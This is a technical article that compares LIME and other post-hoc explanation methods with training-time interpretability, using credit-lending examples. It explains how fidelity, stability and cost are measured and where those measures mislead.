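# How training-time interpretability compares with LIME and other post-hoc explanations on fidelity, stability and cost

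## What is being compared, and how LIME works

Machine-learning models such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees often predict well, but a person cannot tell from their parameters how they reach a given prediction. Explainable machine learning has two broad strategies for explaining these "black box" models. One is to explain the model from the outside after training, by observing how it responds to different inputs. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is among the most widely used methods of this kind. The other strategy is to change the training itself so that the finished model is easier to explain.

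In Austria, a mobile telephone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Automated credit assessment* (2025), then held that such information must let the customer understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Stating how much a change in the data would have changed the result might meet that standard, but handing over the algorithm does not. LIME produces something close to such a statement.

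American lenders face a similar duty. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the US credit rules from the federal consumer finance regulator (the CFPB), requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. Those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The explanation therefore has to be short and true of the model, which is harder the more complicated the model is. Lenders nonetheless use black-box models in these decisions, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. According to *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026), financial institutions commonly use LIME and a related method, SHAP, to make up for the opacity of these models.

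### Three arrangements

The lender could avoid the problem by using only a white-box model, one simple enough to read directly. Credit scoring has long used such models, and *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) lists several modern methods that learn scorecards with a few whole-number points per factor. In a linear model, each coefficient gives the direction and size of one input's effect with the other inputs held constant. But when two inputs are correlated, the coefficients no longer separate their contributions properly, as Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) point out in their survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

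Researchers disagree about whether white boxes are less accurate than black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a white box is often just as accurate for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms Rudin's team tried differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors, is no more accurate than a three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes. Mumuni and Mumuni take the more common view that accuracy and interpretability trade off against each other, though they grant that simple models are competitive on simple problems. Both positions make the answer depend on the dataset, so an experiment on explaining black boxes is hard to interpret unless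 it also gives the accuracy of a white box on the same data.

In the second arrangement, the lender trains a black-box predictor, $f$, and then uses a separate explainer, $g$, to explain its predictions without changing $f$. This is a post-hoc method. When $g$ is a white-box model fitted to imitate $f$, it is called a surrogate, and it may imitate $f$ everywhere or only near one input, in which case it is a local surrogate. Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if $g$ matched $f$ perfectly, nobody would need to keep $f$. This is correct, but it does not show that $g$ is wrong near the applicant whose refusal needs explaining, which is the only place a local surrogate has to be right.

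Rudin's second and stronger objection is that a surrogate can reproduce a predictor's outputs while relying on different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so COMPAS might produce the same pattern without depending on race in any other way. Most fidelity scores are based on agreement between outputs, so they are weaker evidence of how a predictor works than they appear.

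In the third arrangement, the lender also uses a black box but trains it with explanation in mind. Some training-time methods change the architecture so that the predictor produces an explanation with each prediction. Others keep an ordinary network and change the training objective so that a surrogate can imitate the network more easily. Mumuni and Mumuni expect such methods to improve faithfulness but warn that the added constraints can harm accuracy. Rudin's first objection still applies wherever $f$ and $g$ remain separate models. Training can narrow the gap between them, but closing it entirely would make the black box a white box.

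### LIME step by step

LIME explains one prediction at a time and needs nothing from the predictor except its outputs. It explains the prediction for an input $x$ in five steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of $x$. For a text, it deletes random words; for an image, it greys out random patches; for a table of numbers, it draws new values.
2. It runs the predictor on every copy and records the outputs.
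3. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from $x$.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, using only a small number of features.
5. It presents the coefficients of that linear model as the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $\xi(x)$ is the explanation for $x$, and $G$ is the set of candidate surrogates, in practice linear models. The function $\pi_x$ assigns the weights. The fidelity loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on the complexity of $g$. For linear surrogates the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

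$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Each $z$ is one altered copy, and $z'$ is the same copy in a form a person can read, such as a list of which words are present. $D$ is a distance, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The complexity penalty $\Omega(g)$ is zero if $g$ uses at most $K$ features and infinite if it uses more. Finding the exact best $K$ features would take too long, so LIME first selects features with the lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

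The distinction between $z$ and $z'$ lets LIME explain a prediction in words even when the predictor works on inputs people can't read. It also limits what LIME can explain. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No list of present and absent patches could explain that label, since the tone is in all of them.

In an early example, LIME exposed a flaw in a classifier that its accuracy alone would not have revealed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99% of the posts that contained "Posting" belonged to the atheism class.

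### A worked example

Suppose a lender uses a predictor to estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The predictor takes two inputs, the applicant's debts as a percentage of yearly income and the number of payments missed in the past two years. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.50. An applicant with debts at 50% of income and three missed payments scores 0.60, so the lender refuses the application.

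For the distance $D$, let ten percentage points of debt count as one unit and one missed payment as another. A kernel width of $\sigma^2 = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$ then halves the weight at distance 1 and cuts it to a sixteenth at distance 2. Five samples, the first of them the applicant, are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Sample | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Weight | Predictor $f$ | Surrogate $g$ |
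|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (applicant) | 50% | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 40% | 3 | 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 1/16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |

Weighted least squares gives the surrogate

$$g = 0.607 + 0.120\,u_1 + 0.099\,u_2$$

where $u_1$ is the debt ratio's difference from 50%, in tens of percentage points, and $u_2$ is the number of missed payments minus three. Near this applicant, then, ten more points of debt raise the predicted probability of default by about 0.12, and one more missed payment raises it by about 0.10. With $K = 1$, LIME would keep only the debt ratio, and the lender would give debt as the reason for the refusal.

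Fitting the same five points without the weights leaves the debt coefficient at 0.12 but raises the coefficient for missed payments to 0.18, which makes missed payments the main reason. The applicant and the predictor are the same as before, but sample 5, where the predicted risk drops steeply to 0.20, now counts for more. Both fits are correct, but they describe neighbourhoods of different sizes. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, hold that every method that divides a prediction among its inputs depends on a choice of this kind, and for LIME the choice is which neighbourhood counts as local.

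The example leaves out one feature of LIME's standard code for tabular data, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) dissect in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. By default the code cuts each feature into four bins at the quartiles of the data. The surrogate sees only whether a sample falls in the same bin as the applicant, so its coefficients refer to statements like "debt ratio between 45% and 60%". The code draws 5,000 samples, choosing each feature's bin independently of the others, and can therefore produce combinations that no real applicant would have. The weight of a sample depends on how many of its $d$ features fall in a different bin:

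$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{number of features in a different bin}}{2\nu^2}\right), \qquad \nu = \sqrt{0.75\,d}$$

If a sample differs from the applicant in all $d$ features, this formula gives it a weight of $e^{-2/3}$, or about 0.51, for any $d$. A sample that shares no bin with the applicant therefore counts about half as much as one that shares every bin, so the weighting is only weakly local.

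Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, if the predictor is linear, default LIME's coefficients are proportional to the true ones, and features that the predictor ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But the explanation depends on the applicant only through which bins their feature values fall into. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, up to noise, while two very similar applicants on either side of a boundary can get quite different ones.

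Several experiments in this area also include SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For each feature, SHAP calculates how much the expected prediction changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features' values could become known. These contributions add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. One version, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with a different weighting formula and no complexity penalty.

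### What training can change

Training a predictor means searching for the parameters that minimise a loss, usually some measure of prediction error. Regularisation adds a penalty to that loss for a property the designer does not want. A familiar penalty is the sum of the squared parameters, which discourages extreme values. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, penalise being hard to explain instead:

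$$\hat{f} = \underset{f}{\arg\min}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[\,\ell(f, x_i, y_i) + \gamma\, R(f, x_i)\Bigr]$$

For each of the $N$ training examples, $\ell$ is the error in predicting the true answer $y_i$ from the input $x_i$, and $R$ is large when $f$ is hard to explain near $x_i$. The regularisation weight $\gamma$ sets how much $R$ counts relative to $\ell$, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training. The formula resembles LIME's, but $R$ changes the predictor itself, while LIME's penalty $\Omega$ only keeps the surrogate simple.

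In the lending example, such a penalty would act on the gap at sample 5, where the predictor gives 0.20 and the surrogate 0.41. Training would push $f$ towards a gentler slope there. If people with one missed payment really default far less often than people with two, the gentler slope makes the predictions worse. If that difference is an accident of the training data, smoothing it away does not hurt accuracy and may improve it. Only testing on held-out data can show whether the gain in explainability reduces accuracy.

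The claim at issue is that training for explainability yields explanations that are more faithful to the predictor than LIME's, vary less, and require less computation. Each part is plausible. A predictor that learned to stay close to a simple model should be easier to imitate. An explainer built in advance does not need fresh random samples, which make LIME's coefficients vary from run to run, or thousands of calls to the predictor for each applicant. But a method can use one of these mechanisms without the other. Plumb and colleagues retrain the predictor and still use LIME to explain it. A method that replaces LIME with its own explainer changes both the training and the explainer, so a better score might owe little to the training. The choice of measure also matters, because Shanklin and colleagues show that three established measures of faithfulness can disagree about which of two explanations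 is more faithful.

Whatever their scores, post-hoc methods can be used on a model that cannot be retrained. LIME works on any predictor that someone can query. The Austrian telephone operator bought its assessments from Dun & Bradstreet and could not have retrained the model behind them, and an outside auditor usually cannot retrain the model either. Retraining also does not help explain past decisions. A retrained model is a different predictor, so even a faithful explanation of its output does not give the reasons for a refusal that the old model produced.

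## How fidelity, stability and cost are measured

Researchers have no standard set of scores for comparing explanation methods. Two studies may report "fidelity" on scales that run in opposite directions, and at least three different quantities are called "stability". An explainer can score well on one version of a measure and badly on another.

### Global fidelity

Global fidelity is how closely the explainer $g$ reproduces the outputs of the predictor $f$ over a whole dataset. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) gives a general form:

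$$\text{Fidelity}(f, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q\bigl(f(x_i), g(x_i)\bigr)$$

Here $Q$ is any score that compares two outputs. If $Q$ is 1 when both models give the same label and 0 otherwise, the result is label agreement, the share of inputs on which the two models agree. The formula doesn't use the true outcomes, so an explainer that copies the predictor's mistakes scores higher than one that corrects them. This is right if the aim is to explain this predictor.

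Another common choice is the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks cases. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who did not, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. To measure fidelity, one replaces the true outcomes with the predictor's own labels. The AUC is then the probability that $g$ gives a higher score to an applicant whom $f$ refuses than to one whom $f$ accepts. *Pre-hoc and Co-hoc Explainability* (Acun and Nasraoui, 2025) uses AUC for both accuracy and global fidelity, so readers need to check which one a given figure refers to.

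In this example, a lender has six applicants and refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 0.50. The last column shows the effect of halving every output of the explainer.

| | Predictor $f$ | Explainer $g$ | $g$ halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.350 |
| Applicant B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.275 |
| Applicant C | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Applicant D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Applicant E | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
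| Applicant F | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| **Label agreement** | | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| **AUC** | | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| **Mean squared error** | | 0.015 | 0.108 |

The predictor refuses A, B and C, while the explainer refuses only A and B, so their labels agree for five of the six applicants. The AUC is calculated by pairing each applicant the predictor refused with each one it accepted. The explainer ranks eight of these nine pairs correctly, with the one error being that it puts C below D. Halving the explainer's outputs would make it accept everyone, but the AUC would stay the same because the ranking wouldn't change. A high AUC therefore shows that the explainer orders applicants much as the predictor does, but not that the two would make the same decisions.

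Label agreement can be high for a useless explainer when most applicants get the same decision. If the predictor accepts 95 applicants in 100, an explainer that accepts everyone, whatever their debts or payment history, agrees with it 95% of the time. Squared error can also make such an explainer look good. If the predictor gives 0.9 to the five applicants it refuses and 0.1 to the rest, an explainer that gives everyone the average, 0.14, has a mean squared error of only 0.03. Its AUC does reveal the problem, because it is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

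Constant explainers occur in practice. *s-LIME* (2022) includes a case where a very narrow kernel put nearly all the weight in LIME's fit on the input being explained. This left the surrogate with almost nothing to learn from, so it predicted a constant.

A better safeguard is to compare the explainer with a constant directly. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines a skill score for this purpose:

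$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{D(g, f)}{D(r, f)}$$

$D$ is the mean squared difference between two models' outputs, and $r$ is a reference predictor such as a constant. A skill score of 1 means $g$ matches $f$ exactly, 0 means it does no better than $r$, and a negative score means it does worse. When $r$ is the average of $f$ over the evaluated inputs, the skill score is $R^2$, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses to measure fidelity. In the table above, $R^2$ is 0.78 for the original explainer and −0.60 for the halved one.

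Any average over a dataset can also hide which people get unfaithful explanations. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022), a small decision tree imitated a predictor less well for one sex than for the other, with an AUC gap of 8.1 percentage points. The predictor's own accuracy differed by only 3.6 points between the sexes.

### Point and neighbourhood fidelity

LIME fits a new surrogate $g$ for every input, so there is no single $g$ to test over a whole dataset, and fidelity has to be measured locally. Point fidelity compares $f$ and $g$ at the explained input, neighbourhood fidelity averages the same comparison over nearby inputs, and each measure has two versions.

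Acun and Nasraoui count matching labels. With $\hat{y}_f$ and $\hat{y}_g$ for the two models' labels, and $N_k(x)$ for the $k$ data points nearest to $x$:

$$\text{PF}(x) = \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_f(x) = \hat{y}_g(x)\bigr], \qquad \text{NF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x' \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}_f(x') = \hat{y}_g(x')\bigr]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so higher is better. Plumb and colleagues use the expected squared error instead, for which lower is better, though they too call it fidelity:

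$$F(f, g, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\Bigl[\bigl(g(x') - f(x')\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $N_x$ is a probability distribution over inputs near $x$. If it puts all its weight on $x$ itself, the formula gives point fidelity.

Label agreement and squared error can give very different pictures of fidelity. If the predictor gives an applicant a probability of 0.99 and the surrogate gives 0.51, both scores lead to refusal, so the labels agree. But the squared error is $0.48^2 \approx 0.23$, close to the maximum of 0.25 for two probabilities on the same side of 0.50. If the predictor gives 0.51 and the surrogate 0.49, the labels differ but the squared error is only 0.0004.

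The LIME surrogate from the earlier lending example shows the same thing over a neighbourhood. It made the same decision as the predictor on all five samples, so its label-agreement score is 1. Its mean squared error is about 0.009, and 94% of that comes from the applicant with a single missed payment. The predictor puts that applicant's risk at 0.20, and the surrogate puts it at 0.41. An applicant who used the surrogate to estimate how far clearing two missed payments would lower the predicted risk would get a very wrong answer, despite the perfect label agreement.

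When the outputs are probabilities, squared error has a useful interpretation, which Burger derives from the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what then happens (1 or 0). Suppose the event really did occur with probability $f(x)$. Forecasting $g(x)$ instead of $f(x)$ would then raise the expected Brier score by

$$\bigl[g^2 - 2gf + f\bigr] - \bigl[f - f^2\bigr] = (g - f)^2$$

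If the predictor's probabilities are correct, the squared error is thus the loss from relying on the surrogate. This interpretation fails when $g$ is not a probability, which can happen with LIME because its linear surrogates can output values below 0 or above 1.

Squared error also depends on the scale of the outputs. Plumb and colleagues rescale the target variable in their regression tasks to a variance of 1, but for their classification task they explain logits, the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities. An error of 0.05 is therefore not comparable between the two. The scale matters even within one task. If training halves every difference between a predictor's outputs, the differences between a least-squares surrogate's outputs also halve, and the squared error falls to a quarter. $R^2$ does not change, because the surrogate still explains the same share of the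 variance in the predictor's outputs. A training-time method can thus lower squared error by flattening its predictor, even if the surrogate fits no better relative to that variance.

Point fidelity alone is weak evidence. A surrogate that outputs the constant $f(x)$ for every input has perfect point fidelity at $x$ but contains no information about any feature. SHAP has perfect point fidelity by construction because its contributions add up to the prediction, but only if the explanation lists every feature. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, which introduced the LEAF evaluation toolkit, therefore scores explanations after cutting them to the few features a person would see. In one of its examples, the predictor's output was 0.72, and the four largest SHAP contributions accounted for only 0.67.

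### Which inputs count as neighbours

Every local score depends on the neighborhood $N_x$, which differs between studies. Plumb and colleagues rescale every feature to a variance of 1, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input. Acun and Nasraoui use the nearest real data points.

Burger tested how much the size of the neighbourhood matters, using a small neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. For 50 inputs near the network's decision boundary, Burger fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 noisy copies and scored it on 4,500 new ones. The mean squared error was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood but 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the explained input. The overall score is an average of regional errors, weighted by how many samples fall in each region:

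| Distance from the input | Share of samples | Squared error | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Overall | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

More than three quarters of the "local" score came from points that were not especially close. The problem gets much worse with more features. About 4% of samples from this noise distribution land within 0.3 of the centre in two dimensions, but fewer than two in a billion do in ten dimensions.

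In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) measure fidelity on test points drawn uniformly from a sphere around $x$, and report it for a range of radii. On a similar crescent dataset, LIME's surrogates matched the predictor less closely inside small spheres than inside large ones, because they followed the overall direction of the boundary and missed its local direction.

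Plumb and colleagues found the opposite trend on a dataset of house prices, where LIME's error rose slightly as the neighbourhood widened. The two results are probably compatible. A classifier's output changes quickly at the decision boundary and levels off near 0 or 1 further out, where even a crude surrogate is accurate. A regression model has no such plateaus, so a straight line fits it worse over a wider neighbourhood. Burger also deliberately chose the hardest inputs, while Plumb and colleagues averaged over ordinary ones. In general, one can't predict whether a wider neighbourhood will raise or lower a score.

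When the neighbourhood is an input's $k$ nearest neighbours, increasing $k$ makes the label-agreement score less local. If $k$ covers the whole dataset and $g$ is one fixed model, every input has the same neighbourhood, so its score equals the global agreement. A fixed $k$ also covers a wider region for unusual applicants, whose nearest neighbours are further away than those of typical applicants.

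Samples made by adding noise are also less realistic than real neighbours. Burger added Gaussian noise to five numerical features from a census dataset, and about 73% of the resulting records were impossible, mostly because their capital gains or losses were negative. Most people have zero for both, so noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations between the features made no difference, whereas redrawing real records produced no impossible ones. Impossible records are a poor test of how a lender's model treats real applicants, but they might be useful for probing the model's logic.

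A measure can also favour an explainer that uses similar samples or perturbations. The LEAF toolkit scores local fidelity on the kind of synthetic neighbourhood on which LIME minimises its error, and its developers acknowledge that this could favour LIME. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports a similar effect for feature ablation, which removes features and records how the output changes. Feature ablation often scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on a faithfulness measure that uses similar perturbations. *ABLE* (2025) scores each rival method on a neighbourhood from that method's own sampling procedure, so the fidelity figures in a single table refer to different sets of inputs. A fair comparison fixes $N_x$ first and uses it for every method, ideally with inputs that none of them used for fitting, though the choice may still suit one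 method better.

### Three measures called stability

#### Repeatability

Repeatability is whether a method gives the same explanation when someone runs it again on the same input. LIME draws random samples, so its answer can change. LEAF runs the explainer many times on one input (50 in its experiments) and compares the features that each pair of runs selected, using the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

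If one run selects debt, missed payments, income and age, and another selects debt, missed payments, income and employment, they share three of the five distinct features, so $J = 0.6$. The score is the average $J$ over all pairs of runs. It ignores the coefficients, so two runs that give the same features opposite signs would count as identical. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* instead measures the angle between the runs' coefficient vectors. Any explainer without randomness scores 1 on either version, even if it always returns the same wrong explanation.

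#### Explanation stability

Explanation stability is how little the explanation changes between nearby inputs. With $e(x)$ for the explanation of $x$, usually a list of coefficients, Plumb and colleagues measure the expected squared change:

$$S(f, e, N_x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\Bigl[\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert_2^2\Bigr]$$

Lower is better. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, look for the worst case instead and divide by the distance between the inputs. Their measure is a local Lipschitz ratio, the steepest rate at which the explanation changes within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

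$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

Suppose the refused applicant's explanation has coefficients of 0.12 for debt and 0.10 for missed payments. A neighbour at distance 1 has coefficients of 0.09 and 0.14, and another at distance 0.1 has coefficients of 0.12 and 0.12.

| | Change in explanation | Squared change | Change divided by distance |
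|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour at distance 1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| Neighbour at distance 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.20 |

If both neighbours are equally likely, the expected squared change is 0.00145, mostly from the distant neighbour. The worst-case ratio is 0.20 and comes entirely from the close neighbour.

Finding the true maximum is hard because most explainers provide no gradient. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search for it with a limited number of trial inputs, only 40 for LIME and SHAP, so their estimates are lower bounds and a longer search could find a higher value. They also propose a weaker version that uses only real test points within the radius. It is trivial to compute and suits categorical data, where tiny changes to an input make no sense. Neither version has an ideal value, so they use both only to compare methods.

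Poor repeatability inflates both measures. Suppose each run of an explainer adds independent random noise with total variance $v$. This noise adds $2v$ to the expected squared change, even when $x$ and $x'$ are the same input. It affects the Lipschitz ratio more, because the noise does not shrink with the distance in the denominator. LIME's poor stability scores may therefore be partly due to sampling noise, which more samples would reduce without any retraining.

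A low $S$ is not always good. The constant explainer has a perfect $S$ of 0. Halving all the coefficients divides $S$ by four, so flattening a predictor improves this score just as it improves squared error. If the predictor treats two similar applicants differently, faithful explanations must differ too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept this for debugging a model, but argue that an explanation meant to give insight into the underlying phenomenon should ignore such quirks. Stable explanations are also different from smooth predictions. Plumb and colleagues point out that a linear model with large coefficients has outputs that change steeply, yet one linear explanation fits it everywhere.

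#### Fidelity variation

Acun and Nasraoui cite Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola for their stability measure but compute something else. They take the fidelity scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$ of the test inputs in sequence and average the jumps between successive scores:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lvert s_{i+1} - s_i \rvert$$

Lower fidelity variation is supposed to mean more stable explanations. But the formula uses only the explanations' fidelity scores, so two explainers could give entirely different reasons for every decision and still have identical fidelity variation.

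The result also depends on the order of the test set. Scores of 1, 0, 1, 0 produce three jumps of size 1, so the variation is 1. Sorting the same scores into 0, 0, 1, 1 leaves one jump, and the variation falls to 1/3. Consecutive rows of a test file usually aren't similar applicants, so a jump between them doesn't measure how the explanation changes between similar applicants. An explainer that is wrong about every input scores 0, 0, 0, 0, which gives it the best possible variation, 0.

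If the order is random, the expected fidelity variation is the average difference between two scores picked at random. For point fidelity by label agreement, where every score is 0 or 1, that is about $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the labels agree. An explainer that agrees on 60% of inputs should have a variation near 0.48, and one that agrees on 90% should have one near 0.18. In this case fidelity variation adds no information, because it can be calculated from the average fidelity. For neighbourhood fidelity, it adds useful information about the spread of scores across inputs. But this spread tends to shrink as $k$ grows, because each score averages more comparisons and the neighbourhoods overlap more. For one fixed explainer, it reaches 0 once every neighbourhood is the whole dataset.

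### Cost

A training-time method costs more before the first explanation, and a post-hoc method usually costs more for each one. Let $T$ be the extra training time, $t_0$ the time per explanation for the post-hoc method, and $t_1$ the time per explanation for the training-time method. After $n$ explanations the two have cost the same extra time if

$$T + n\,t_1 = n\,t_0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n^{*} = \frac{T}{t_0 - t_1}$$

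This $n^{*}$ is the break-even count, the extra training time divided by the time saved per explanation. If training takes an extra 60 seconds and each explanation then takes 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5, the method breaks even after 150 explanations. Acun and Nasraoui report 5.10 seconds of extra training for one of their methods, which then takes 0.011 seconds per explanation against 0.381 for LIME, so its break-even count is 14. If $t_1$ is not smaller than $t_0$, the method never makes up the extra training time.

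The formula is only as accurate as its value of $T$. A lender that retrains its model every month spends $T$ each time. Choosing the regularisation weight takes more time. Acun and Nasraoui tried five values, and each value needs a full training run. If $T$ covers only the extra seconds in the final run, it leaves out most of the computing time used to find that run.

Times also depend on the hardware and on which steps are timed. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, ask developers to report either how computation grows with problem size or the average time per explanation on a stated machine with stated settings. They suggest, for instance, averaging over 1,000 runs on a single-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. *ABLE* times everything from drawing the samples to fitting the local model. Timing only the fitting would give a lower figure even though the method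 was no faster.

The number of predictor queries, meaning how many times an explainer has to run the predictor, doesn't depend on the machine. LIME's default for tabular data is 5,000 queries per explanation. This takes a fraction of a second for a small model, but an outside auditor who paid a hundredth of a cent per query would spend 50 cents on every explanation. Checking repeatability takes many more queries. Running LIME 50 times on each of 100 inputs, as the LEAF experiments did for each combination of dataset, predictor and explanation length, takes 25 million. An explainer already fitted during training may need no queries, unless it also adjusts to each new input.

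### What the scores leave out

All the measures so far are proxies, because a computer can calculate them without asking anyone whether the explanation helped. Plumb and colleagues, borrowing terms from Doshi-Velez and Kim, call such tests functionally grounded. A human-grounded test measures how well people do a simplified task when given the explanation. Plumb and colleagues ran a test of this kind on their own method.

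Asking people which explanation they prefer does not measure what they can do with it. Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, separate fidelity from persuasibility, which is how useful and comprehensible people find an explanation. They warn that an explanation people like may not show how the system works, and that a developer who optimises for satisfaction could persuade users instead of informing them. For example, a refused applicant might well prefer a short, plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

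The scores also don't measure the predictor's internal computation. Rudin objects that a surrogate can match a predictor's outputs while relying on different inputs, and this objection applies equally to a white-box model trained alongside the predictor.

Suppose the number of missed payments in every real record rises and falls exactly with the number of calls from debt collectors. If the predictor uses only missed payments and the explainer uses only calls, the two agree perfectly on real neighbours, and every fidelity score is as good as it can be. Independent Gaussian noise breaks the link between the features and exposes the explainer's error. The noise creates unrealistic samples, which make it a poor guide to real applicants, but those samples can reveal that an explanation names the wrong feature. Realistic neighbourhoods can't reveal this when the features always move together.

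Burger found a milder version of this in the census data. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure to explain the outputs of a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, for 250 people, using samples drawn from their nearest real neighbours. Shuffling the columns of those samples, which breaks the links between features, changed the most important feature in 16% to 20% of cases. The squared error on real neighbours stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066, so fidelity scores could not have been used to choose between the explanations. Even a fresh draw from the same neighbours, without shuffling, changed the top feature in 8% of cases.

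One way to check the reasons an explainer gives is to test it on a model whose reasons are already known. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, lists twelve studies that did this with linear models, decision trees or small networks with hand-set parameters. If such a model uses only three features, one can count how many the explainer finds. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers missed more of the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and feature-importance methods gave features the wrong weights. This test can catch a bad explainer, but passing it is weaker evidence that an explainer is good, because the black boxes that need explaining are usually more complicated than any model whose reasons are known in advance.

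## How LIME itself scores on fidelity, stability and time

Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, tested LIME on models whose reasons they already knew. They trained logistic regression and naive Bayes models on 20 datasets. In both kinds of model, the logarithm of the predicted odds is a sum with one term per feature. For logistic regression:

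$$\log\frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} = w_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m x_m$$

The true contribution of feature $m$ is therefore $w_m x_m$. Rahnama and colleagues used three methods to explain the log-odds and compared the results with the true contributions. Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they included local permutation importance, which swaps in other records' values for one feature and averages the change in output. The averages for logistic regression were:

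| | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the true contributions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Cosine and Euclidean similarity to them | 0.70 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.39 | 0.65 and 0.39 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio (lower is more stable) | 2.17 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

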